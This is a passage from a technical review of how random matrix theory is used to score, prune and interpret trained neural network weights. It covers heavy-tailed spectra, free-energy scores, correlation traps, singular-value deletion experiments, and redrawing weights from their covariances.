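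Martin and Mahoney had proposed a truncated power law, which holds only up to a largest eigenvalue, so part of the disagreement is about how strictly to take the term "power law". A fitted α can still summarise how quickly a tail thins out when the tail is not a power law, and Thamm and colleagues accept it as a heuristic for comparing spectra. But interpreting the tail as a sign of correlations at all scales depends on a constant exponent, so the physical analogy loses most of its support if the exponent changes along the tail.

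Language models depart from the theory in another way. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained models with a billion weights on between 20 and 400 billion tokens (pieces of words). After 20 billion tokens, the attention matrices began to form a power-law tail, as the theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens onward, they developed outliers and several narrow peaks, and fitted neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law. The models kept improving during this time. The other large matrices stayed closer to a power law, but their fit also got worse with more training.

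Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Their evidence that it is necessary is weak because it comes from one family of models, in which every network formed the tail early. If spectra of this kind are normal in well-trained language models, the 2021 score fits them with a curve of the wrong shape.

### The free-energy account

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, repeated the 2021 comparison with the same version of WeightWatcher. They compared each score's ranking of the networks with the accuracy ranking, using the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A low score should go with high accuracy, so −1 would be perfect. On the old ResNet, VGG and DenseNet weights together, the correlation was −0.87 for α̂, −0.89 for the spectral norm, and +0.54 for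 α alone, which is the wrong direction.

They then took the weights that torchvision, a standard library of image networks, distributed in May 2026. Across eight families of networks, the correlation for α̂ was +0.53. Part of this correlation could come from comparing different architectures, which Martin and colleagues had advised against. But among the ResNets alone, the correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.20. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the newer weights are in some sense over-regularised because developers have tuned them so finely. The relationship found in 2021 seems to have held for networks trained with the methods of that time.

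Mahoney co-wrote this work, which proposes a new score with a statistical derivation. A network can be split into its last weight matrix W and everything before it, which turns each input into a list of features. In the derivation, the weights in W are drawn at random from a bell curve, and a number p controls how small they tend to be. The probability of the correct training answers, averaged over all such draws, is high if the features are so good that many ordinary last layers would give the right answers. The negative logarithm of this average probability is the Bayes free energy, so a low free energy means good features.

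Computing this would normally require the training data. Wilson and colleagues remove the data by assuming a squared-error loss, a network that fits its training targets exactly, and a last layer that is the smallest one able to do so. Under these assumptions, everything about the features that matters for the free energy is already contained in W. The other terms depend only on the training labels, so they cancel when one compares networks trained on the same dataset. If the last layer has m outputs and its singular values are sᵢ, the remaining part is

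F(W) = (1/2m) Σ (p sᵢ² − ln sᵢ²) + ½ ln(2π/p)

The first term penalises large weights, and the logarithm penalises directions in which the matrix barely responds. If we choose the p that makes F smallest, the formula reduces to a constant plus

½ ln(arithmetic mean of sᵢ² / geometric mean of sᵢ²)

For singular values of 3 and 1, the squares are 9 and 1, their arithmetic mean is 5, their geometric mean is 3, and this term is about 0.26. It is zero when all the singular values are equal.

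A score that favours equal singular values does not obviously reward heavy tails, but Wilson and colleagues connect the two with a family of spectra that has two parameters, κ and β. The family includes the Marchenko–Pastur law as a limiting case, and its spectra can have heavier tails even if no individual weight is unusually large. They prove that, when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, each κ has one best value of κ/β, and that at this value F falls as κ grows.

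However, as κ grows in this way, the spectrum approaches the Marchenko–Pastur law. Wilson and colleagues explain that a random matrix would not fit a demanding training set. Among the networks that do fit, their score favours those whose spectra are closest to random. In the original theory, by contrast, better training moves the spectrum away from the Marchenko–Pastur law. The new derivation may explain why the spectrum is related to a network's quality, but it gives little support to the rule that a heavier tail is better.

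The new score did better than α̂ on the current torchvision networks, with a correlation of −0.71 across the same eight families. It failed on vision transformers and on networks that use dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) just before the last layer. For language models, the correlations were −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models, a random ordering would give a correlation at least as strong as −0.77, positive or negative, about one time in ten. The models in each family also range widely in size, and larger models usually perform better, so the score would need to predict performance better than the number of weights does.

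Wilson and colleagues also followed networks through training, where F tracked the test error with correlations above 0.9. For the image networks, they got this result by setting p from the point in training where the test error was lowest. When they set p from the weights alone, the correlation was very poor, so developers could not yet use the method to decide when to stop training an image network without a test set. For the language models, both ways of setting p worked.

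### Correlation traps

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, test for overfitting by randomly shuffling all the entries of a trained weight matrix and computing the spectrum of the result. Shuffling destroys any learned arrangement, so the spectrum should follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. They call any eigenvalue that still lies clearly above the law's upper edge a correlation trap.

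An eigenvalue can survive shuffling if some weights are very large. In the earlier 250 by 1,000 matrix, whose random singular values go up to 1.5, a single weight of 2 produces a singular value near 2.3 wherever it is placed. A learned pattern of the same strength, spread evenly over the matrix, changes each weight by only 0.004, and shuffling erases it. A trap is therefore a sign of unusually large weights, despite its name, and Prakash and Martin report that several such weights together usually cause it.

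Prakash and Martin looked for traps in networks that grok, and kept training them long after the delayed jump in test accuracy. They used a small network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps, a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, and an eight-layer transformer that learned to combine facts. All three later lost part of their test accuracy while their training accuracy stayed at or near 100%. Prakash and Martin call this anti-grokking.

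| Modular addition | Average test accuracy | Average traps per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 40% | 0 |
| After grokking | 97% | 0 |
| Anti-grokking | 68% | 4.9 |

The other two networks showed the same pattern. The first layer of the MNIST network averaged 7.5 traps by the end. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, reduced this to 2, and test accuracy fell much less. The overall size of the weights did not explain the traps, because the count stayed at zero in the first two phases even when Prakash and Martin changed that size.

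The table also shows no traps in a network that has only memorised its training data, just as in one that generalises well. So an absence of traps is not evidence of good generalisation, although the test can detect one way in which large weights accumulate late in training.

Traps are not always harmful either. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual traps with random vectors, most replacements either had little effect or lowered the network's test accuracy further, so its accuracy partly depended on them. One trap in the first layer of the MNIST network did cause errors. The network classified nearly all images of pure noise as "5", and replacing that trap greatly reduced this bias. To tell harmful traps from harmless ones without data, Prakash and Martin feed random inputs to the network with and without the trap and compare the outputs. This requires running the network as well as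 inspecting its weights.

They also found many traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight language models from OpenAI. They present this as a reason for further testing, since nobody has linked those traps to worse performance. The controlled evidence comes from three small training runs.

### Which network is better, and what it computes

A future score that ranked every pair of networks correctly would help someone choose between two downloadable networks, and it might help a developer notice when training had gone wrong. It would be much less useful for explaining why either network gives a particular output.

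If a classifier has ten classes, swapping the two rows of its last matrix that produce the "cat" and "dog" scores doesn't change the singular values or the list of weights, so α̂, the free energy and the expected number of traps stay the same. But the network now calls most cats dogs and most dogs cats, and if it was 95% accurate on every class, its accuracy falls below 80%. Training would not normally produce such a network, which is why a spectral score can work in practice. The score depends on training having matched the singular vectors to the task, and it doesn't show whether this happened.

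Borodin and colleagues observed something similar in real language models. They continued training general models on specialised text, such as mathematics, which greatly improved the models' results on school-level word problems but barely changed their weight spectra. Restoring the old singular values while keeping the new singular vectors did not change the models' quality. They also tried to find which attention heads, the separate units of the attention layers, mattered most for the new skill. Ranking the heads by their exponent, or by how well a power law fitted them, worked about as well as ranking them at random. The new ability was in the singular vectors, which don't affect α̂ or the free energy.

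## Do the parts of the weights that look random affect the output?

Parts of the weights that look random can affect the output. In the earlier example of the 250 by 1,000 matrix W = X + θuvᵀ, a learned pattern of strength θ = 0.6 is too weak to produce an outlier, so the spectrum looks like that of the random part X alone. If the layer receives the input v, the random part produces an output of length about 0.5, and the pattern adds 0.6 in the direction u. For a typical random input of length 1, the pattern adds only about 0.02, because in 1,000 dimensions such an input has a component of about 0.03 along v.

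The noise is also spread over all 250 output directions, so only about 0.03 of it falls along u. If the next layer uses the component of its input along u, it receives 0.6 from the pattern and 0.03 from the noise. A pattern that leaves no outlier can therefore be nearly 20 times as strong as the noise in the direction the next layer uses.

Whether the random part matters depends on the data. Suppose the inputs have a total variance of 1. The random part then contributes 0.25 to the variance of the output, and the pattern contributes 0.36 times the input variance along v. If the inputs vary equally in all 1,000 directions, the pattern accounts for about 0.14% of the output variance. If half of their variance lies along v, it accounts for 42%. The weight matrix is the same in both cases, so they can't be distinguished by testing the weights alone.

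### Comparing weights with activations

The comparison that Staats and colleagues made between singular vectors and the activation covariance shows whether real networks match their weights to their data. For each input singular vector vₖ of a weight matrix, they measured the largest overlap with any of the covariance's main directions f₁, f₂, and so on:

Oₖ = maxⱼ |vₖ · fⱼ|

The squares of a vector's overlaps with all the directions fⱼ add up to 1. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so the average square is 1/768. Where an overlap in BERT is above 0.5, a single direction accounts for more than a quarter of the singular vector's squared length.

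The results differ by type of matrix. Besides the attention matrices, each transformer layer has an up-projection, which maps the activations to a larger number of neurons, and a down-projection, which maps them back. Llama also has a gate-projection, which controls how much of each neuron's signal passes through. Staats and colleagues found the following in the tenth layer of Pythia and Llama.

| Matrix | Pythia | Llama |
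|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Large outliers with high overlap | The same, and the key and value matrices also have small outliers with high overlap |
| Attention-output | No clear outliers or overlap | No clear outliers or overlap |
| Up-projection | Outliers with high overlap at both ends | Outliers with high overlap, including at the small end |
| Down-projection | Outliers with high overlap at both ends | Little overlap and no small outliers |
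| Gate-projection | None in this model | Similar to the up-projection |

The pattern changes somewhat with depth. In Pythia's fifteenth layer, the largest singular values of the attention-output matrix overlapped with the data, but the small singular values of the down-projection did not.

Overlap also develops at different times in different parts of the weights. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training. At the start there was no overlap, because the weights and activations were both random. After 1,000 updates, the largest singular directions of every matrix type had begun to align with the activations. Some alignment is expected, because each update to a weight matrix is built from the layer's inputs. Alignment later faded in the attention-output matrix but increased in the query, key and value matrices. The smallest singular values of the two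 projection matrices gained most of their overlap late in training.

The overlap shows that a singular vector points in a direction that is special in the data, but not how much the data vary along it. The maximum runs over all the covariance directions, so a high overlap could come from one along which the layer's inputs hardly vary.

### Deleting singular values

A more direct test is to delete part of a matrix and see how the output changes. Any weight matrix is a sum of terms sₖuₖvₖᵀ, one for each singular value sₖ, where vₖ is the input direction and uₖ the output direction. For an input x, setting sₖ to zero removes sₖ(vₖ · x)uₖ from the layer's output. As in the two-pixel example, the size of this change depends on both sₖ and the data, so deleting a small singular value can change the output more than deleting a large one.

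Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of each Pythia matrix by size and divided them into ten equal groups. They deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type and measured the rise in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so a model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

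Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values raised perplexity sharply for every matrix type. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values had steadily less effect. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall, and only a few of their singular values mattered much. In the up- and down-projections, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle of the spectrum. In the published version of the work, Staats and colleagues report that deleting the values that depart from the random law generally raised perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk.

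These results support using random matrix theory to find a network's most important weights. They also show that pruning singular values by size alone can remove important ones, especially in non-square matrices, where training can push singular values below the range expected for a random matrix.

### Before and after fine-tuning

The importance of small singular values also depends on whether one deletes them before or after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and deleted a tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. When they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning, accuracy stayed within the variation among five random seeds. When they deleted it after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. In the published version of the paper, the smallest tenth could be the third most influential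 of the ten groups after fine-tuning. Deleting the largest tenth greatly reduced accuracy in either order.

Staats and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the small singular values, and that these become important only after fine-tuning. This would explain why some earlier studies found that deleting small singular values improved a model while others found that it did harm. But a model can also use fine-tuning to make up for values deleted beforehand, which it can't do for values deleted afterwards. A fairer comparison would also give the model some further training when the deletion comes after fine-tuning.

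They also suggest that pruning could undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it behave as its developers intend. The BoolQ experiment makes this plausible, but a model that answers yes/no questions is very different from a safety-trained chatbot, which they did not test.

### Larger language models

Dewage and colleagues made similar deletions in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They used an estimated Marchenko–Pastur edge to separate the singular values of the attention matrices into outliers and bulk. They then tested the models on HellaSwag, which involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and MMLU, which tests knowledge of academic and professional subjects. Random guessing gives a score of about 25% on each.

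| Model | Singular values deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 outliers | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk, as many as there were outliers | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 47,676 from the bulk of the attention-output matrices | 82.1% → 78.9% | 66.0% → 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 from the bulk of the value matrices | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% |

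Deleting the outlier singular values reduced Mistral to guessing, while deleting the same number of bulk values from LLaMA-2 left much of its ability intact. However, these are different models, and each bulk result comes from one random choice of singular values. Bulk values clearly mattered in LLaMA-3's value matrices. Deleting 7,013 values, all below the edge and about a fifth of the total in those matrices, left the model scoring no better than chance on MMLU. It kept much more of its ability on HellaSwag, so testing only on HellaSwag would have made the damage look far smaller.

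The dividing line is also too low to separate learned singular values from random ones. For a square matrix, the median-based noise estimate that Dewage and colleagues use, combined with the standard formula for the edge of the random bulk, puts the line at twice the median squared singular value. In a random square matrix, the largest squared singular value is about six times the median, so their rule would label about 31% of the singular values as outliers. In the query matrices of the LLaMA models, it labels about 37%, or roughly 1,500 out of 4,096. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is approximate. Their results mainly compare large singular values with small ones, and many of the "outliers" may belong to the random bulk.

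### Small changes that alter the prediction

Later layers also affect how much a deletion matters. This is simplest to study in the unembedding, the last matrix of a language model, because only the softmax function follows it. The unembedding gives each token a score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied ten models with between 70 million and 8 billion weights. For each model, Xu took the 5% of input directions with the smallest singular values, replaced the activations' component along them with its average, and compared the effect with that of random changes of the same length.

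The changes along the smallest singular directions moved the logits less than the random changes, as expected, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much as the random changes did. The singular values measure movement across the whole vocabulary, with every token weighted equally, whereas the prediction depends mostly on differences between the few plausible tokens.

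If a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each as the next word, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε moves the logits by a squared distance of 2ε². This changes the prediction by about ε²/2 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. The same change to the logits of two very improbable words moves the logits just as far but hardly affects the prediction. Xu found that the smallest directions carry a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

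These directions matter a great deal for some predictions and little for others. The total change in the prediction exceeded that of the random changes in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu's measurements cover small singular values whether or not they look random, but the results undermine a common reason for ignoring such values, which is that deleting them barely changes the matrix.

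### Random layers that a network needs

In all these cases, the small singular values might contain something learned that the tests missed. Staats and colleagues also tested layers that contain nothing learned. They trained two networks with four hidden layers on CIFAR-10, but froze the first two layers of one network at their random starting weights. That network reached 46% accuracy, while the network with no frozen layers reached 53.5%.

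They then deleted singular values making up 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The ordinary network still scored 50%, but the partly frozen one did no better than chance. Its first two layers were random by construction, so they would pass any test of randomness, yet the network could not work without them. A random matrix still passes on information about the input because it mixes the pixels in a fixed way, and the later layers had learned to use that mixture.

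In a second experiment, a network with three hidden layers reached 44% accuracy with lazy training (an output multiplier of 15) and 53% with ordinary training (a multiplier of 1).

Staats and colleagues then deleted the smallest 20% of the singular values in the three hidden layers of each network. This significantly reduced the lazy network's accuracy but had a negligible effect on the ordinary network's. The gap persisted until about 90% of the singular values were gone and both networks were close to guessing.

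### Pruning with the Marchenko–Pastur law

Engineers prune networks so that they take less computation to run. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* uses that distribution to decide where to cut. Its most literal method fits a Marchenko–Pastur bulk to each weight matrix and removes or thins out the part below the upper edge. A second method, called SER (sparsify, estimate, restore), uses the fit only to set how much to cut from each layer. It first removes too many weights, then restores the most useful ones. The baseline is magnitude pruning, which deletes the individual weights closest to zero.

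The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16, an image classifier built from transformer layers. The full network scores 85.11%. All the methods retrain the network for one pass through the training data after each round of cuts.

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Direct use of the edge | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.16% | 85.14% | 84.98% |
| 30% | 84.46% | 84.55% | 84.55% |
| 50% | 81.67% | 82.57% | 83.27% |
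| 70% | 67.44% | 71.53% | 77.94% |

The random law helps most when pruning is heavy. At a 70% cut, the literal method beats magnitude pruning by about 4 points, but SER beats the literal method by more than 6. The paper considers deleting everything below the edge too coarse for modern vision transformers, and it does not treat every direction there as noise. Even within one trained ViT-B/16, it shows one layer whose spectrum fits the law almost perfectly and another whose spectrum fits it badly.

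A combination of magnitude pruning and SER also worked on other image networks. Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by 4.5 points in DeiT-Tiny, 2.6 in DeiT-Small and 1.7 in DeiT-Base, three sizes of one transformer design. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points in the larger ViT-L/16 and 0.4 in ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Larger networks in the same family generally lost less accuracy, perhaps because they have more weights they can do without. The comparison with other pruning methods covers only ViT-B/16, so it is unclear how much the random law contributed to the success on the other networks.

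Because the networks are retrained after each cut, these figures show that a network can learn to do without the removed weights, but not that those weights had no effect on its outputs before the cut.

The paper's theory gives a condition for safe removal that does depend on the data. Let R be the part removed from a layer, h(i) the layer's input for training example i, and Lᵢ a bound on how much the later layers can amplify a change. The damage is at most

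B = (2/n) Σᵢ Lᵢ maxₖ |(R h(i))ₖ|

where n is the number of training examples and the maximum is the largest change in any one neuron. Training usually penalises large weights, so removing weights also lowers the penalty. If B is smaller than this saving, pruning improves the training objective. The removed weights enter B only through R h(i), so the same cut can be harmless on one dataset and harmful on another.

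Random matrix theory applies when R is independent of the data and of the rest of the network. In the 250 by 1,000 example, the random part changes the output by 0.5 in total but any one neuron by only about 0.03, and the change per neuron shrinks as the layer grows. The partly frozen network violates the independence assumption because its later layers learned from the outputs of the matrix that Staats and colleagues then cut. The pruning paper does not calculate the amplification bound Lᵢ for modern transformers, and it describes the random law as a practical signal for allocating cuts, not a guarantee.

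Ettori applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to activations instead of weights. The method runs the network on a sample of data, keeps the activation directions whose variance lies above the edge the law predicts for random data, and retrains the smaller network to imitate the larger one. It removed 80.9% of BERT-base's parameters, and average accuracy on three language tasks rose by 1.8%. ResNet-50 lost 47.7% of its parameters and gained 0.7% in accuracy on CIFAR-10. Unlike a weight spectrum, this criterion depends on the inputs. It could still discard a low-variance direction that decides between two close answers, as in Xu's experiments, and the retraining makes it hard to tell how often that happens.

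For someone who has only the weights, a layer whose spectrum closely fits the Marchenko–Pastur law is a good one to try pruning first, checking the result on data. But the close fit doesn't justify leaving the layer out of an explanation of the network's outputs, because a network can need even a layer that training never changed.

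## Can a trained network be replaced by random weights with the same statistics?

The partly frozen network that Staats and colleagues trained needed its random layers to work, but it may not have needed those exact random numbers. If other numbers with the same statistics would also work, the statistics explain what the network does, and the exact numbers reflect only the random seed. Whether they would work depends on which statistics one keeps and whether one adjusts the rest of the network to the new numbers.

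### The same singular values, a different function

Let D be the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and B the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). Both have singular values 2 and 1. But D maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 0), while B maps it to (0, 1), which points in a different direction and is half as long.

Every matrix has such counterparts. Let Q and R be rotations, meaning matrices that preserve all lengths, including reflections and reorderings of the coordinates. Such a matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. If W′ = QWR, then

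W′ᵀW′ = RᵀWᵀQᵀQWR = Rᵀ(WᵀW)R

R rotates the eigenvectors of WᵀW but does not change its eigenvalues, so W′ has the same singular values as W. In the example, B is D with its two inputs swapped.

In a network f(x) = Aσ(Wx), replacing W with WR changes the output to f(Rx). If x is a photograph and R reorders its pixels, the new network gives each photograph the label that the old one would give to a scrambled copy. Its weight matrices still have the same spectra. In the earlier 250 by 1,000 layer, the spectrum puts only 250 constraints on 250,000 weights.

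Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, fixed the singular values of a digit classifier's layers and trained only the singular vectors. Accuracy on MNIST rose from chance to about 90%. Accuracy was similar for spectra with tail exponents α of 2–6, 10–12 and 18–20, although according to the theory behind WeightWatcher only the range 2–6 is a sign of good training. The same architecture reaches 96.8% when training can also change the singular values, so they do contribute something, and they may contribute more on harder data.

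In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) gave random layers either the singular vectors or the singular values of trained layers from image networks. They then measured how much of a layer's input a linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. The decoder reconstructed more with the trained singular vectors than with fully random layers in 11 of 13 networks, but tended to reconstruct less with the trained singular values. Trained singular values usually stretch a few directions strongly and the rest weakly, so when the directions are random, they probably weaken many in which the data vary a lot. This measures the information a layer passes on, not the network's accuracy.

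### Very wide networks in the lazy regime

The exact random numbers matter least in very wide networks. Suppose the hidden layers grow wider while the depth, the input and the output keep their size. Let the entries of each weight matrix be independent, with mean 0 and variance C_W/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves that the untrained network then approaches a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The covariance K(x, x′) describes how the values at x and x′ vary together from one random draw to another. One can compute it layer by layer:

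K⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾(x, x′) = C_b + C_W E[σ(z) σ(z′)]

Here z and z′ are normal random numbers with covariance K⁽ˡ⁾, C_b is the variance of the constants that each neuron adds, and E is the average over random draws. Each neuron's total is nearly normal because it sums many independent contributions, and an average over many neurons hardly varies between draws. Beyond the first layer, the distribution of the weights matters only through its variance.

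For two perpendicular inputs to a ReLU network with C_W = 2 and no added constants, the formula gives a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Deeper random networks of this kind therefore give more similar outputs for unrelated inputs.

Lazy training keeps this predictability. Under the straight-line approximation around the starting weights θ₀, everything depends on how similar the output gradients are for different inputs:

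Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. With suitable scaling, it too approaches a fixed value as the network widens, and it stays there during training. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, one step of gradient descent changes the output at x by

Δf(x) = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

so each training example xᵢ, with target yᵢ, moves the output in proportion to its own error and to its similarity to x. If the output starts at zero, training ends at

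f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their targets. With a single training example whose target is 1, and with Θ(x₁, x₁) = 2 and Θ(x, x₁) = 1, the final output at x is 0.5. The starting weights have dropped out of the formula. The architecture, the variance of the starting weights and the training data settle the whole function. If the output does not start at zero, some of the random start survives in the outputs for new inputs, and the formula gives the average over seeds.

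This result lets us redraw the starting weights and train again, but not redraw the finished weights, because lazy training stores the labels in tiny coordinated changes that work only with those particular starting weights. In a very wide network, the spectrum therefore stays almost random whether the labels are true or shuffled, although the function depends on the labels y. So even here, the weight statistics explain the function only in combination with the training data.

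Hanin notes caveats about network size and initialization, but the main restriction is that the gradients must stay as they were at the start of training. Feature learning changes the hidden activations and therefore the gradients. The kernel then depends on the data and the labels, and an exact account requires comparing gradients along the whole training path.

### Redrawing a network from its covariances

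Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023), in *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, propose a random copy for networks that have learned features. They keep the weight covariance of each layer, which treats the incoming weights of each neuron as one sample. For a layer with M neurons it is

C = WᵀW / M

For D this matrix has 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and for B it has 0.5 and 2, so the covariance distinguishes two matrices that the spectrum cannot. It does not distinguish D from the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), which gives the same two outputs in reverse order. In general, the covariance keeps the singular values and the input singular vectors vₖ but loses the output singular vectors uₖ. The loss does no harm if one adapts the next layer to the new outputs, and the procedure includes this step:

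1. Train a network and compute the covariance Cⱼ of each layer j.
2. Draw a new first layer, W₁ = G₁C₁^(1/2). The entries of G₁ are independent normal random numbers, and C₁^(1/2) is the matrix whose square is C₁.
3. Run the training images through the old and the new first layer. Find the rotation A₁ that brings the new activations closest to the old ones on average, which takes one singular value decomposition.
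4. Rotate the next covariance to match, Ĉ₂ = A₁ᵀC₂A₁, and draw the second layer as W₂ = G₂Ĉ₂^(1/2).
5. Continue through the hidden layers. Then either rotate the trained classifier, which is the last weight matrix, or train a new one on the new activations.

Step 3 uses the trained network's activations on real images, so the procedure needs data as well as weight statistics.

A single rotation per layer can be enough because of averaging. The similarity of the hidden activations for two inputs x and x′ is

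(1/M) Σᵢ σ(wᵢ · x) σ(wᵢ · x′)

where wᵢ holds the incoming weights of neuron i. This is an average over independent samples, and its typical error shrinks as 1/√M, so two wide layers drawn from the same distribution produce nearly the same similarities between all pairs of inputs. Two sets of activations with the same pairwise similarities can differ only by a rotation. Guth and colleagues prove that all sufficiently wide networks drawn from the same covariances compute nearly the same function, with one error term per layer that shrinks as the layer widens. The theorem concerns networks built by this procedure, and whether gradient descent produces such networks is an open problem.

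### Where the redrawn network keeps its accuracy

Guth and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with scattering networks. These are convolutional networks whose spatial filters are fixed wavelets, small wave patterns of various sizes and orientations, so training sets only the weights that combine the filtered signals. At the largest width, a trained network with seven hidden layers scored 92%. The redrawn network scored 85% with the rotated classifier and 89% with a new one.

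Most classifiers with comparable but unlearned layered features score below 83%, so the learned covariances seem to matter. But Guth and colleagues also cite a kernel from an infinitely wide, untrained convolutional network that reached 90%. An accuracy of 85% or 89% therefore does not prove that the covariances hold most of what the network learned.

Whitening the weights is a more direct check. Guth and colleagues trained 50 networks, averaged their covariances after alignment, and multiplied each weight matrix by C^(−1/2), where C is the averaged covariance. If the covariance were the only learned structure, this would leave independent random numbers. The share of eigenvalues outside the Marchenko–Pastur range fell from over 25% to 8% in the sixth layer, and only 2% remained outside in the second. They conclude that trained spectra depart from the Marchenko–Pastur law mainly because of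 the covariances, rather than the power laws that Martin and Mahoney proposed. Since many kinds of random matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, the agreement does not prove that the whitened weights are normally distributed.

Redrawing may work because of how these networks train. In the fourth layer, training mostly stretched the whole population of neurons along certain directions and hardly changed the neurons' positions relative to one another. The trained matrix was approximately the starting matrix times C^(1/2), so it was still a random sample, now with covariance C. Whitening the trained weights would nearly recover the starting ones.

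Narrower networks lose more accuracy when their weights are redrawn. On ImageNet, the normal distribution did not model the weights adequately at the widths people use in practice. The method also needs fixed wavelets, because ordinary convolutional networks learn spatial filters that select particular orientations and frequencies, and a single normal distribution cannot reproduce them. Guth and colleagues suggest using a mixture of normal distributions, but they did not test it.

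The rotation part of the idea extends somewhat further, to ordinary ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. Across networks trained from different random starts, the activations in most layers grew more alike after rotation as the width increased. But in the last few layers, the remaining difference was about as large as the activations themselves.

Even in the successful case, the trained network is 92% accurate and the redrawn network 85%, so at least 7 of every 100 test images get the right label from the trained network and a wrong one from the redrawn network. Those outputs depend on something that the covariances, the alignment and the rotated classifier do not preserve.

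A statistical model can also fit trained weights closely without capturing the function the network computes. Hirst and Ramgoolam (2025), in *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks*, found that independent normal entries describe the weights of MNIST networks well before training but badly afterwards. A 13-parameter normal model that allows correlations between weights fitted well throughout training, though deviations appeared in wide layers. But this model gives the same probability to a weight matrix and to a copy with its neurons renumbered, so a new draw from it would not preserve which neuron connects strongly to which. Hirst and Ramgoolam compared weight statistics and did not test the accuracy of redrawn networks.

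### Redrawing layers without alignment

Mason-Williams and colleagues show how much the alignment matters. They trained 100 fully connected networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, then replaced the weights of one layer at a time. Resetting the first layer to its own starting weights lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points, while resetting any other layer lowered it by 1 to 7. Replacing any layer with new random weights from the same starting distribution lowered accuracy by about 87 points, to the level of guessing.

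The old starting weights and the new random weights have identical statistics, so the difference comes entirely from the particular numbers. The other layers had adapted only to the original draw. This experiment does not test the proposal of Guth and colleagues, who redraw the weights from the trained covariances and rotate each later layer to match.

Single layers of a transformer are easier to replace. Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Pythia model with a billion weights. The full model scored 47.7% accuracy on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia text. The table shows the average accuracy after replacing one matrix.

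| Matrix replaced | Its own starting weights | New random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| Attention-output | 42.7% | 42.4% |
| Up-projection | 33.3% | 32.2% |
| Down-projection | 41.1% | 41.0% |

A transformer layer adds its result to a running total that bypasses the layer, so most of the signal survives when one layer stops working. That would explain why the choice of random weights hardly matters. In GPT-2, giving a single layer new random weights often had a negligible effect.

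A trained model stops working when all its weights are redrawn at random. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues redrew all the matrices of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, matching the mean and variance of each trained matrix. The loss was very poor, even when they kept the trained matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations into predictions. *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for four models that handle both images and text. With weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 64–88% to 12–24%, where guessing gives 20%.

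Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on both trained models and models whose weights were redrawn at random with the same statistics. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model described each feature, and they scored the feature by how well its description predicted where it was active. Features from the random models often scored about as well as those from the trained models, so a high score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. However, only the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

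*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) finds that the representations of different tokens become more alike as random layers are added to a transformer, much as the correlations rose in the ReLU calculation. Adding layers should have improved performance on decimal addition, but it did not. A design that shapes the random attention matrices to keep the representations distinct did better.

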